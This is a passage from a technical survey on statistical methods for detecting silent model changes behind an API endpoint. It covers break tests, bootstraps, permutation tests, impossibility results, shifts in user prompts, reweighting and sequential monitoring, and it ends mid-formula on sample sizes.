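Dropping the straight line and the noise law leaves several assumptions in place:

| Assumption | Fixed prompt set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of X is stationary (the same throughout) | Yes, by design | Only while users' habits stay the same |
| X has an upper and a lower bound, and no value between them is very rare | Yes, if the observer picks prompts to cover the range | Often not, because very long prompts are rare |
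| μ and σ are smooth | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scores vary at every value of X | Not where every answer passes | Not where every answer passes |
| The noise is independent over time | Not if server load affects scores | Not if server load affects scores or users ask follow-up questions |
| The noise is independent of X | Not for pass-or-fail scores | Not for pass-or-fail scores |

Smoothness would fail if the provider sent prompts above a certain length to a different model, since μ could then jump at that length. An observer with live traffic can handle rare lengths by excluding prompts beyond some limit, but will then miss changes that affect only those prompts. The assumption about the distribution of X is harder to satisfy. *Testing for Structural Change in Time-Varying Nonparametric Regression Models* (Vogt, 2015) relaxes it by allowing inputs whose distribution drifts slowly.

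Pass-or-fail scores violate the last assumption because the shape of their noise depends on the pass rate. At a 50% pass rate, a score is equally likely to be above or below its expected value by the same amount, while at 95%, most scores are slightly above it and a few are far below. The test for μ probably still works, since it mainly requires the noise to average zero and σ to capture its size. The test for σ is more likely to be affected because it uses one estimate of tail heaviness for all values of X.

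The model allows the inputs to be strongly correlated, even over long periods, which helps with live traffic, where one day's prompts resemble the previous day's. It does not allow the same correlation in the noise. Smoothing over prompt length reduces some of the noise correlation, because the answers averaged at one length come from many different days. But if a busy week lowers scores at all lengths, the whole curve drops, and the test can falsely flag a break.

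Repeating the same prompts also makes the noise dependent, though in a less harmful way. A prompt that is unusually hard for its length is hard in both halves, so its effect cancels in the gap between them but still adds to the estimated variance. The test then gives fewer false alarms than intended and misses more changes. An observer with a fixed prompt set would do better to compare each prompt with itself across the two halves. The mix of prompts can't shift in that case, so the main reason for using a curve no longer applies.

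With live traffic, the greatest difficulty is choosing X. Roy and colleagues develop the theory for a single input and state that it extends to several, but the data thin out quickly as inputs are added. In the example with 2,000 answers, each half's estimate had an effective sample size of about 60 answers at each grid point. With the same bandwidth and features spread evenly over the same range, that would fall to about four for two features and less than one for three. A text prompt's topic, language, difficulty and format can all affect the score, but the observer has to summarise the prompt in one or two numbers. A shift in anything these omit can still look like a break in μ.

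### Simulated size and power

Roy and colleagues simulated series with independent inputs, inputs correlated over time and inputs that follow different rules above and below zero. They combined each with normal noise and with two kinds of noise that produce more extreme values. The ranges below cover all nine combinations, at a nominal size of 5%:

| Test | Size | Power, 500 observations | Power, 2,000 observations |
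|---|---|---|---|
| Break in σ | 0–5% | 56–89% | 72–97% |
| Break in either, with correction | 0–2% | 44–74% | 80–92% |

For the test of μ alone, Roy and colleagues report size near zero throughout and low power in smaller samples, improving at 2,000 observations. They simulated only 100 series for each combination, so a single power figure could be off by about 10 percentage points either way.

The simulated change was large. At the break, μ(x) went from 0.9 sin(x) to 0.1 + 0.3x² + 0.1x³ + 0.2x⁴. At x = 2, this raises the expected score from 0.8 to 5.3, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 before the break and 2 after. At x = 1, the two curves almost coincide. The low power for μ may partly reflect the random position of the break, since a break near either end leaves the two halves almost alike. A silent update that lowers a pass rate by a few points would be far harder to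 detect at these sample sizes.

If the data meet the assumptions, an alarm from this test is much stronger evidence of a change than the lack of an alarm is of no change. Suppose one series in ten contains a change as large as the simulated one, and the combined test has a size of 1% and a power of 60%, which is typical of its results with 500 observations. An alarm then raises the probability of a change from 10% to about 87%, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 4%. The test for μ alone has less power in small samples, so the lack of an alarm from it is even weaker evidence.

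A false-alarm rate well below 5% also suggests that the threshold is too strict. The Gumbel formula is accurate only for many grid points. With ten independent points, the formula's threshold of 3.07 gives about 2% false alarms, while a threshold of 2.80 gives 5%. The lower threshold would raise the chance of detecting a uniform 10-point drop from just over a third to just over a half. An observer could find the right threshold by simulating series without a break.

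Other tests of the regression function avoid the split at the midpoint. *Consistent nonparametric change point detection combining CUSUM and marked empirical processes* fits one curve to the whole series. Then, for each possible input level, it adds up over time the residuals from inputs below that level. If the curve changes at some date, residuals of the same sign accumulate on either side of it. With a single input, the test is distribution-free in large samples. *Estimating and Testing Multiple Structural Breaks in Nonparametric Regressions* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) handles several breaks by applying a Fourier transform to the unknown regression function.

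### Tests on whole distributions

A change can also leave the expected score the same. Suppose an endpoint's answers are all about 200 words long, and after an update half have 100 words and half have 300, so the average is still about 200. A test based on the empirical distribution function compares the share of answers at or below each length before and after every candidate date. Here, the share at or below 150 words rises from zero to a half.

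Some tests use other descriptions of the distribution. Fu, Hong and Wang, whose work Roy and colleagues review, use the empirical characteristic function, the averages of cos(sY) and sin(sY) at every frequency s, which together determine the whole distribution. *Kernel-based Method for Detecting Structural Break in Distribution of Functional Data* (2025) uses a kernel to measure how similar two observations are, and looks for the date at which average similarities differ most between the segments before and after it. Its theory covers only independent observations.

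Such tests suit a fixed prompt set. With live traffic, any change in what users ask can change the distribution of scores, which is the problem μ was meant to reduce. An observer has to choose between sensitivity to any kind of change in the outputs and some protection against changes in the inputs.

Self-normalisation deals with serial dependence. As in the Bai–Perron test, the observer compares the averages before and after each candidate date, but the denominator measures how much the running averages fluctuate within each of the two segments, instead of estimating the long-run variance. Numerator and denominator both scale with the unknown long-run variance, so it cancels. *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization* (2021) points out that the observer therefore doesn't have to choose the number of days over which to estimate correlations, which is difficult. Self-normalisation also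 helps with non-monotonic power, the problem that a larger break can be harder to detect. At the true break date, neither segment contains the break, so the break doesn't inflate the denominator.

The cancellation requires the noise to be equally strong throughout. *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity* (2026) describes this requirement with a "variance clock", which records how much variance has accumulated by each date. The clock runs at a constant speed when the noise is steady, but speeds up if, for example, a silent move to lower precision makes scores more erratic from day 45. The usual self-normalised statistic is then no longer pivotal. The paper proposes a statistic that stays pivotal in large samples even when the noise level changes.

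### Permutation tests

All the tests so far rely on large-sample approximations, which a permutation test avoids. To test for a break, the observer shuffles the days perhaps 999 times and counts how often a statistic such as sup-F is at least as large as in the original order. The observer repeats the same search over break dates for every shuffle, so the threshold accounts for the search without a table of critical values.

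A permutation test relies on exchangeability, the condition that every ordering of the data is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this condition as the test's null hypothesis and shows that the p-value is valid for any statistic chosen in advance. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) proves the same kind of guarantee for break tests on data with many dimensions. An observer could apply such a test to embeddings of the answers, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, instead of reducing each answer to a single score.

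Scores that depend on recent server load are not exchangeable, because reshuffling them breaks up runs of good and bad days. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) reports that, in simulations of 10,000 series without a change, permutation p-values led to too many rejections when neighbouring observations were correlated. For the 90-day pass-rate series in the Bai–Perron examples, a permutation test at a single known date would have a false-alarm rate of roughly 26% at a daily correlation of 0.5, about the same as the uncorrected F test.

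The same article proposes circular block permutation, which joins the end of the series to its beginning, cuts the circle into blocks and shuffles the blocks. This keeps most neighbouring scores together. The resulting test is approximate instead of exact, and the blocks have to be long enough to cover the span over which scores are correlated.

Another repair is to adjust the test statistic so that it is pivotal in large samples even when the data are correlated. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) and *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) recommend this after showing that ordinary permutation tests for autocorrelation and trends are invalid without exchangeability, except under strict conditions. The adjusted tests are exact if the data are exchangeable and approximately valid otherwise. The trend test might be useful when an API provider rolls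 out a new version gradually.

*DOMIC* (2026) describes an exact test for exchangeability that measures correlation between neighbouring ranks. A rejection shows that the series is not exchangeable, but no test can establish that a series is exchangeable. For example, a process that always produces the same random-looking sequence of scores is not exchangeable, but nobody could tell that from a single series. So finding no autocorrelation in 90 daily scores does not establish that a permutation test is safe.

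### When nothing is known about serial dependence

A test that assumes almost nothing about the noise law can still need an assumption about dependence over time. In *Testing for Structural Breaks via Ordinal Pattern Dependence*, Schnurr and Dehling (2018) use only the order of consecutive values in two series to test whether the series stop rising and falling together. Extreme scores cannot distort the result, and the variance need not be finite. But the theory requires stationary series whose dependence fades quickly enough.

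Break tests cannot avoid some requirement of this kind. A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date, and ergodic if the share of every pattern, such as three failures in a row, settles at a fixed value in the long run. Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, proved that these two properties are not enough for deciding whether two series come from the same process. A test is consistent if its probability of giving the right answer approaches 100% as the series grow, and every test is inconsistent for some stationary ergodic processes, even when the data are only passes and fails. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes*, conclude that no consistent test can determine whether a series contains a change under these assumptions alone.

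Slow natural variation can look exactly like a break. Suppose an endpoint has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of switching between pass rates of 82% and 78% because of how the provider balances load between two groups of servers. The rules that govern the endpoint never change, and over many decades it spends half its time at each rate. A 90-day series has about a 9% chance of containing a switch, and if it does, its scores may be indistinguishable from those of an endpoint that the provider updated once.

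A few decades of data would reveal this particular pattern. But another endpoint might switch once in 100,000 days, and the class of stationary ergodic processes includes switching at every speed. Ryabko's proof combines ever slower switches in one process, which he tailors to whatever test someone proposes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Two independent runs of the process both produce only passes. The test must eventually answer "same", because it has to be right about a process that produces nothing else.
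2. Each run then reaches a hidden switch, set at random, that decides whether a rare stretch of the output consists of passes or fails. About half the time the two runs have opposite settings and look like two different processes. The test must be right about those processes too, so it eventually answers "different".
3. Much later, each run resets its switch at random, and over a longer period the two runs look alike again. The answer has to return to "same".
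4. Further switches, each slower than the last, repeat the cycle without end.

Both runs come from a single process, so "same" is always the correct answer. Yet no matter how much data the test has, its probability of answering "different" keeps returning to about one half.

The theorem rules out a test that, for every stationary ergodic process, eventually gives the right answer about whether a change occurred, without assuming anything about how fast natural variation averages out. Breaks in a particular endpoint may still be detectable, and a test can still avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm.

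Dating a change is easier than detecting one. If the observer knows that exactly one change happened, Ryabko and Ryabko's method can estimate when. For each possible split, it compares how often every short pattern (pass, fail, pass–pass, pass–fail and so on) occurs before and after, giving less weight to longer patterns. It then picks the split with the largest total difference. This only requires ranking the splits, whereas detection needs a threshold that separates real differences from chance ones, and no threshold works for every speed of natural variation.

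The method can date a change that leaves the pass rate the same but alters how passes and fails follow one another. However, it guarantees only that the error becomes small relative to the length of the series as the series grows. The error could still be many days, and nobody can bound it for a series of a given length. The guarantee also requires the segment on each side of the change to make up a fixed share of the series.

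For an API, outside information could supply the missing knowledge. If a provider's changelog mentions one update in the last quarter without giving the day, the observer can look for the day without first establishing that something changed. Ryabko's *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) describes a similar result for several breaks. An observer who knows how many different processes generated the series and the minimum spacing between changes can find both the number of changes and their dates. That could apply to an endpoint known to alternate between two versions.

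Ryabko and Ryabko also give a classification method. Given sample outputs from two versions known to differ, and a new sample that must come from one of them, it eventually identifies the right version. A customer who had saved outputs from two snapshots could use it to work out which one an alias now serves, but only if the provider has not substituted a third.

### Assumptions that restore a test

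The simplest assumption that makes detection possible again is that scores are independent and follow the same distribution while the model is unchanged. Under this assumption, some tests eventually give the right answer whether or not the model has changed. Weaker assumptions also work if they limit how slowly average scores can settle. An observer might assume that scores depend only on a fixed number of previous days, or that they follow a specific time-series model with a few unknown parameters.

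The most common choice is a mixing condition, under which distant parts of the series become almost independent. For strong mixing, take any event A about scores up to some day and any event B about scores at least k days later. The largest possible difference between P(A and B) and P(A) · P(B) must shrink to zero as k grows, and many tests also require a minimum rate. *Change Point Detection for Nonparametric Regression under Strongly Mixing Process* (Yang, Li and Zhang, 2019) assumes strong mixing and detects a break in the same kind of regression curve as μ by comparing kernel estimates before and after each date. As the sample grows, the test statistic tends to zero if there is no break and exceeds a threshold if there is one.

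A mixing condition can hold and still be of little use for a short series. The endpoint that switches once in 1,000 days satisfies it, since the correlation between its pass rates on two days halves with every 346 days between them. That decay is far too slow for a test on 90 days of data, though it is fast enough for a theorem about infinitely long series. In practice, the observer has to assume that natural variation dies out within a small fraction of the series.

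Ryabko notes that data cannot confirm a mixing condition against the general alternative of a stationary process, and that such a condition is hard to judge informally. The observer has to justify it from knowledge of the service, for example by arguing that load follows a daily and weekly cycle and that a busy Monday no longer affects scores two weeks later. That argument does not cover rarer operational events, such as a provider moving traffic between data centres twice a year. A break test would flag such a move if it changed the scores enough, and the observer could not tell it from new weights using the scores alone.

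## When user inputs change and the model does not

Suppose an endpoint passes 95% of easy prompts and 60% of hard ones, and 30% of users' prompts are hard. The average pass rate is 84.5%. If the hard share rises to 45%, the average falls to 79.25%, although the model answers every prompt as well as before. If there are 200 independent answers a day for 90 days and the hard share rises after day 60, the F statistic for a break at that date is about 84, above the sup-F threshold of 8.68. The test correctly detects the fall in the average, but harder prompts caused it, so an observer would be wrong to infer a silent update.

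A change in user inputs can also hide a model update. Suppose an update lowers the pass rate on hard prompts from 60% to 45% while the share of hard prompts falls from 30% to 21%. The average pass rate stays at 84.5%, so a test on the average has no change to detect, however long the series. The same test on only the hard prompts would give an F statistic of about 86.

In both cases the observer could avoid the mistake by separating easy prompts from hard ones, but real traffic is not labeled by difficulty.

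### How much traffic shifts

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by purpose. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Over about the same period, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, and technical help fell from 12% to 5%.

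These figures cover ChatGPT use, not API traffic. One explanation in the study for the fall in technical help is that programmers moved to coding tools that call models through an API. If so, code became a larger share of requests on some API endpoints as its share on ChatGPT fell. The shifts were mostly gradual, but a break test can flag gradual changes too.

Users also change their prompts in response to the model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *As Generative Models Improve, People Must Adapt Their Prompts*, asked nearly 1,900 people to reproduce a target image in ten attempts. Some used the image generator DALL-E 2 and others used its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. Those using DALL-E 3 did better and wrote longer, more descriptive prompts. The researchers ran one group's prompts through the other group's model and attributed about half of the improvement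 to the model and half to the prompts.

Because these participants adapted without knowing which model they had, users may well adapt to a silent update too. Inputs and model would then change at nearly the same time. Suppose an update raises the pass rate on hard prompts from 60% to 75% and leaves it at 95% on the rest, and users respond by raising the share of hard prompts from 30% to 45%. The average pass rate rises 1.5 points, from 84.5% to 86%. The update alone is worth 4.5 points with the old mix of prompts and 6.75 with the new one. Neither figure is more correct, so an observer who reports the size of a model change has to say which mix of prompts it refers to.

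### Putting the inputs into the regression

One remedy is to include the inputs in the regression. The observer could model each answer's score as a constant, plus a coefficient if the prompt is hard, and test whether either number changes. This works better on individual answers than on daily averages. If hard prompts made up exactly 30% of the inputs every day before the shift and 45% every day after it, a regression on daily averages could not separate the effect of the mix from the effect of a break on the same date.

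The standard tests technically cannot distinguish a change in the relation between inputs and scores from a change in the inputs themselves, because their thresholds assume that the inputs are stationary. Hansen (1998) points this out in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models*. He derived the large-sample distribution of sup-F and several related statistics without assuming stationary inputs, and found that all of them depend on how the inputs change.

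Cavaliere and Georgiev (2019), in *Inference under random limit bootstrap measures*, give a formula for the simplest case, with a single input and no constant. Suppose the score is the length of an answer, which is proportional to the number of items the user asks for. A request for three times as many items carries nine times as much information about the coefficient. The distribution of sup-F depends on how this information accumulates rather than on the number of days elapsed. If requests triple in size halfway through the series, the first 15% of days contain only 3% of the information, and the first 85% contain 73%. A search that trims 15% of the days at each end then behaves like one that trims about 10% in a series with stable inputs. The correct threshold lies between the tabulated values of 8.68 for 15% trimming and 9.71 for 5%, so using the 15% value would give slightly too many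 false alarms.

The error is larger if the inputs also affect the noise. Suppose users switch to harder questions for the last 15 of 90 days, and this makes the daily noise variance 3.5 times as large. An ordinary F test for a change at the date of the switch, with a nominal size of 5%, would give a false alarm about 18% of the time.

The distribution of a regression's inputs can change even when the regression includes no information about prompts. O'Reilly and Whelan note in *Testing Parameter Stability* that when a regression uses past values of the series as inputs, a change in the noise also changes the distribution of an input. This applies to an observer who includes yesterday's score to deal with serial dependence.

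### The fixed-regressor bootstrap

Hansen's solution is to compute a threshold for the inputs that actually occurred. The version for noise whose size varies with the inputs works as follows:

1. Compute F for every candidate date in the real series. Record the largest value and its date.
2. Fit the regression with a break at that date and keep the residuals.
3. Multiply each residual by an independent random number from the standard normal distribution. The results are the artificial scores.
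4. Leave every input exactly where it was in the series, and compute sup-F for the artificial scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial sup-F values at least as large as the real one.

The artificial scores have no relation to the inputs, so their coefficients are zero throughout and cannot break. The inputs still contain any shift the users produced. If that shift tends to make sup-F large, it does so in the artificial series too, and the threshold rises to match. Adding a fitted line back to the artificial scores would not change F, because the regression would absorb it.

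Hansen's theory allows the inputs to shift suddenly or follow polynomial or random trends. In the first worked case, a regression that includes the hard-prompt label should therefore raise a false alarm about 5% of the time in a long series, even though the share of hard prompts jumps.

*Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall, 2017) extended the bootstrap to several breaks. It covers tests of no breaks against any fixed number of breaks, and tests for one more break than the observer has already found. The method adds the randomised residuals to the fitted values instead of using the residuals alone. This also allows a recursive version for regressions that include yesterday's score, in which each artificial score becomes an input for the next day. In simulations where the variance of the noise depended on the past, bootstraps that randomised each residual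 in place outperformed the standard tables even in samples of 480 observations.

Boldea and her co-authors proved these results only for input shifts that shrink as the sample grows, whereas Hansen allowed shifts of a fixed size. According to Boldea and Hall, the version published in 2019 allows the distributions of both inputs and noise to change, abruptly or often. They also recommend taking the residuals from the model without breaks, whereas Hansen took them from the model with one break.

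Allowing the noise to change matters for pass-or-fail scores. The conditions Cavaliere and Georgiev state for Hansen's bootstrap require the average squared noise to stay constant over time. In the first worked case, the variance of a single answer around its expected value is 0.0475 for an easy prompt and 0.24 for a hard one. When the hard share rises from 30% to 45%, the average variance rises by about 27%. This shift in prompts therefore violates the conditions of the method meant to handle it, though the 2019 extension should cover this case.

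Neither version covers noise that is correlated from day to day.

### In what sense the bootstrap is valid

Hansen argued that the bootstrap reproduces the distribution that sup-F would have over all possible histories of the inputs. In *A Bootstrap Stationarity Test for Predictive Regression Invalidity*, Georgiev, Harvey and colleagues call this a long-standing error for strongly persistent inputs, such as an average prompt length that wanders like a random walk. However long such a series runs, its path differs from one history to another. The bootstrap holds the observed path fixed, so its threshold applies to that path rather than to the average over all paths.

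Cavaliere and Georgiev proved that the test still works in a weaker sense. The false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level across many series, each with its own input path and threshold. If the inputs make a single jump of a fixed size, as in the worked cases, the weaker and stronger senses are equivalent because the input path is no longer random in large samples.

An observer with only one endpoint may want a stronger guarantee, that the false-alarm rate is 5% given the traffic the endpoint actually received. Cavaliere and Georgiev prove this under an extra condition, which could fail if users react to the answers. Suppose people who get a bad answer send longer prompts the next day. Each day's prompts then depend on the previous day's noise, so the noise no longer averages zero once the whole history of prompts is known. The 5% rate may not hold for that particular history, even though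 it can still hold across many series.

### Inputs that the regression leaves out

The bootstrap can hold fixed only the inputs that the observer measured. Suppose half of the hard prompts are coding questions, which the model passes 70% of the time, and half are mathematics questions, which it passes 50% of the time. The pass rate on hard prompts is then 60%. If mathematics grows to 80% of the hard prompts, the pass rate falls to 54% even though the model has not changed. A regression whose only input variable is whether a prompt is hard will correctly show that the coefficient has changed, but the observer would be wrong to conclude that the model caused the change.

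Fitting a straight line to a curved relation has a similar effect, because the line's slope changes when user inputs move to another part of the curve. The bootstrap starts from the same line, so it cannot correct for this.

Georgiev and colleagues studied omitted inputs in forecasts of stock returns. If returns depend on a persistent variable that the regression leaves out, standard tests can make an unrelated persistent variable appear to predict them. To check for this, they test whether the regression's residuals drift slowly instead of fluctuating around zero. They set the test's threshold with a fixed-regressor bootstrap.

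An observer of an API could run the same check after regressing scores on prompt features. Slow drift in the residuals would show that the regression is missing something and should not be trusted. Georgiev and colleagues note that the omitted variable can stand for other kinds of misspecification, including a coefficient that varies over time, which for an API would be a model update. The check therefore cannot distinguish an unmeasured input from an update.

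### One density or two in the curve test

The test by Roy and colleagues compares two whole curves of expected scores, so it avoids the problem with straight lines. But its published formula divides both halves by the same pooled density of prompt lengths, so a shift in those lengths can cause a false alarm.

Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the densities of prompt length in the two halves, and f(x) their average. If μ is the same throughout, the two estimates are approximately

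μ̂₁(x) ≈ μ(x) · f₁(x) / f(x)  and  μ̂₂(x) ≈ μ(x) · f₂(x) / f(x)

so the gap between them is

μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₂(x) ≈ μ(x) · [f₁(x) − f₂(x)] / f(x)

Suppose the pass rate at some length is 80% in both halves, while the density there rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The estimates are then 64% and 96%, a gap of 32 points created entirely by the users. In the earlier example with 2,000 answers, a gap of about 22 points is enough for an alarm. (The article uses n for the size of both the half and the whole sample. On another reading of its formula the gap is half as large, but it still isn't zero.)

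Roy and colleagues assume that the inputs are stationary, which makes f₁ and f₂ equal. Even then, the pooled formula understates the standard error of the gap, because it does not account for chance differences between the halves in the number of prompts near a given length. With a pass rate of μ and noise variance σ², the true standard deviation of the gap is √(1 + μ²/σ²) times the formula's. For a pass rate of 80%, σ² is 0.16 and the factor is about 2.2. With ten grid points and a threshold of 3.07, the false-alarm rate would be about 84%.

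If the observer counts failures instead of passes, μ is 20% and the false-alarm rate drops to about 6%. The data are the same in both cases, so a sound test should give the same result whichever outcome the observer codes as 1.

Dividing each half by its own density solves both problems. The estimate for the first half becomes approximately μ(x) · f₁(x) / f₁(x), which is μ(x), and likewise for the second. Chance variation in the number of prompts cancels in the same way. Roy and colleagues' proof uses separate densities, but the formula in their main text does not. Their program probably used separate densities too, since their simulations gave very few false alarms. An implementation based on the main-text formula needs this correction.

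If the inputs shift, the standard error also needs a separate density for each half, so the published 2/f(x) should become 1/f₁(x) + 1/f₂(x). If the density at some length falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the published version understates the standard error by a fifth, because few prompts of that length remain in the second half. With both corrections, the test should tolerate a shift in prompt length in large samples, but this goes beyond what Roy and colleagues proved. The test would still be vulnerable to shifts in anything other than length.

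### Inputs that drift slowly

Vogt designed a test for inputs that do not stay stationary. To estimate the expected score at time u and input x, he averages the scores of prompts that are close to x and were sent close to u. He divides by the total weight of those same prompts, so the local density of the inputs cancels. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between the estimated curves at all pairs of times and over all inputs:

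S = constant × ∫∫ [ ∫ (m̂(u, x) − m̂(v, x))² π(x) dx ] du dv

The weight function π(x) lets the observer concentrate on certain inputs. A large S means that the curve changed at some point.

The theory requires the inputs to be locally stationary, meaning that over any short period they behave approximately like a stationary series. A gradual shift toward longer prompts meets this requirement, but a large customer who joins on one day and doubles the traffic breaks it, because the input distribution jumps. Every input to which π gives weight must also remain reasonably common at all times.

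Vogt's main results assume that the regression function changes smoothly over time, so the test suits a gradual rollout better than an overnight replacement. It could still flag a sudden change, since the curves before and after would differ, but his main theorems on power do not cover that case. The noise may vary in size with both time and input but must not be correlated over time.

The observer can also limit the comparison to two separate periods. Vogt did this to test whether a model of financial volatility had the same shape in two crises. For an API, the observer could compare the month before a suspected update with the month after it, leaving out the days in between.

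Because S approaches its large-sample distribution slowly, Vogt recommends a bootstrap. It estimates one curve for the whole period, multiplies each residual by a random number, and adds the result to the curve's value at the original input. This resembles Hansen's bootstrap but uses a flexible curve instead of a line.

### Why assumptions are unavoidable

Hansen's method requires the right formula, and those of Roy and colleagues and of Vogt require a smooth curve. For inputs measured on a continuous scale, no useful test separates model changes from input shifts without an assumption of this kind.

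A conditional two-sample test uses inputs and scores from two periods to test whether scores have the same distribution at every input, even if the distribution of inputs differs between the periods. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) proved a hardness theorem for this problem in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every pair of continuous distributions that satisfy the null hypothesis, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, however large the change and however many answers the observer collects.

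Suppose an update lowers one endpoint's pass rate from 80% to 60% on every prompt, and the observer describes each prompt by a number between 0 and 1. A second endpoint's model never changes. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into a huge number of tiny cells, each randomly labeled A or B, and this second model passes 80% of prompts in A cells and 60% in B cells. Its users send almost only A prompts before the supposed update and almost only B prompts after it, so its overall pass rate also falls from about 80% to about 60%.

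If the cells are small enough, almost certainly no two prompts fall in the same cell, and the observer has no way to discover the labels. The data from the two endpoints look alike. A valid test must stay silent at least 95% of the time for the second endpoint, where nothing changed except the inputs. It must therefore stay silent about as often for the first, where the pass rate fell by 20 points. (The theorem itself is about continuous scores, but the argument is the same for passes and failures.)

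The curve tests can have power because they assume smoothness, meaning that a model's pass rate does not jump between 80% and 60% for almost identical prompts. This is a substantial assumption for language models, because two prompts of the same length may have nothing else in common, and rewording a question can change the answer. Smoothness is more reasonable when the observer's features come closer to capturing what makes a prompt hard.

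### Repeating prompts

The argument fails if the same prompts occur in both periods. The second endpoint could mimic a model change only because no prompt appeared twice in the same cell. If the observer sends an identical prompt before and after, its label stays the same, and its pass rate can change only if the model changes.

This allows an exact permutation test that shuffles the period labels separately for each prompt. The test requires no assumption about how the pass rate depends on the prompt, and the number of answers to each prompt can differ between the two periods. Like other permutation tests, it can still flag a change in server load as a model change.

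A fixed prompt set meets this requirement by design. Live traffic can meet it in part, for example when an application fills in the same few templates or many users ask the same question.

An observer can also store a sample of live prompts and resend it later. Suppose a company resends 1,000 of last month's prompts, and 80 that passed now fail while 30 that failed now pass. The pass rate has fallen by 5 percentage points. If the service had not changed, each of the 110 differing results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but a temporary fault could affect many of them at once. The company also has to pay for the extra requests and needs permission to store what its users wrote.

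### Reweighting one period to match the other

If resending prompts is impractical, the observer can give more weight to prompts that have become rarer and less to those that have become more common. Each later answer gets the weight

r(x) = f₁(x) / f₂(x)

which is the density of its input in the first period divided by the density in the second. In the first worked case, hard prompts get a weight of 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67, and easy prompts 0.70/0.55, or about 1.27. The reweighted average is 84.5%, the same as before the shift, so the false alarm disappears. In the second case, the weights are about 1.43 for hard prompts and 0.89 for easy ones. The reweighted average is 80%, which reveals a decline of 4.5 points that the raw average hid.

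Lee and colleagues use such weights to convert the conditional problem into an ordinary two-sample comparison. They demonstrate the method with tests that train a classifier to tell the two periods apart and tests that use a kernel to measure how far apart their distributions are. Both kinds can detect changes other than a shift in the average.

The method works only if every kind of prompt occurs in both periods. If users start to upload pictures in the second period, there are no earlier answers to compare. Prompts that become very rare are almost as difficult, because a few answers then get very large weights. If the share of hard prompts falls from 30% to 13.5%, the loss of precision is tolerable. If it falls from 30% to 1%, each hard prompt gets a weight of 30, and 1,000 reweighted answers give only about as much precision as 105 unweighted ones.

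The weights are easy to calculate for two known types of prompt, but with many features the observer has to estimate r(x), and errors in the estimate can look like a model change. Reweighting also fails when the old and new prompts barely overlap, which may happen if users adapt their prompts to an update.

### Asking whether the date still matters

In their other approach, Lee and colleagues treat the period as a variable. If the model has not changed, knowing the period does not help predict the score once the prompt is known. Statisticians call this conditional independence and have many tests for it.

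One of these tests, the generalised covariance measure, uses each prompt to predict the answer's score and the period the answer comes from. It then multiplies the two prediction errors for each answer and averages the products. If later answers tend to score worse than predicted from their prompts, the average moves away from zero. The test can miss changes that cancel out. For example, an update that raises the pass rate by 10 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the rest may leave the average at zero.

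Such tests usually assume that the period labels are random, but here the observer has a fixed number of answers from each period. Lee and colleagues solve this by discarding a few answers. They draw at random how many of the kept answers come from the first period, take the rest from the second, and shuffle them. With 1,000 answers from each period and one reasonable setting, the procedure keeps 1,819 of the 2,000. The converted test has the same large-sample guarantees as the original and needs the same assumptions to avoid the hardness theorem.

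Both approaches compare two periods that the observer chose in advance and assume that the answers are independent. An observer searching for an unknown change date would need a stricter threshold, as with the sup-F test.

### Monitoring as answers arrive

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weights in continuous monitoring. It builds on conformal prediction, which ranks each new observation by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the ranks are uniformly distributed. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against uniformity. Without a change, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so an observer can check the result every day without accumulating false alarms.

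The weights adjust the ranks for a mild shift in the inputs, so that such a shift alone should not raise an alarm. A second monitor looks only at the inputs. If only the first monitor raises an alarm, the more likely cause is a change in how scores depend on inputs. If both do, the inputs may have shifted too far for any reweighting to correct. The researchers tested the method on tabular and image data, not on commercial APIs. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only if the weights are exact, and in practice the monitor has to estimate them.

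The methods differ in what they require and in the mistakes they leave possible:

| Method | Main requirements | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or resent prompts | Identical prompts in both periods | Misses changes that affect only other prompts |
| Separate test for each prompt type | Narrow types, with enough answers in each | Mistakes a shift within a type for a model change |
| Regression with fixed-regressor bootstrap | The right formula and inputs, and noise uncorrelated over time | Mistakes a shift in an omitted input for a model change |
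| Reweighting | All kinds of prompt in both periods, and accurate weights | Cannot judge new or vanished kinds of prompt |
| Conditional independence test | The assumptions of the chosen test, and independent answers | Misses changes the chosen test cannot detect, such as those that cancel out |
| Weighted conformal monitoring | Accurate weights that keep up with the traffic | Mistakes a shift the weights do not capture for a model change |

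Testing each prompt type separately also calls for a Bonferroni correction. With five types, the sup-F threshold is 12.16, the same as for a sequence of up to five break tests. The F of 86 for hard prompts in the second worked case would still exceed it. Using dozens of narrower types protects better against input shifts, but it reduces power because the threshold rises and each type has fewer answers.

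## How large, widespread and lasting a change must be to be flagged

Suppose an endpoint passes 80% of an observer's prompts and the observer wants an 80% chance of flagging a fall of size d with a 5% test. If the observer knows the date of the possible change and the answers are independent, the number of scores needed on each side of that date is approximately

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

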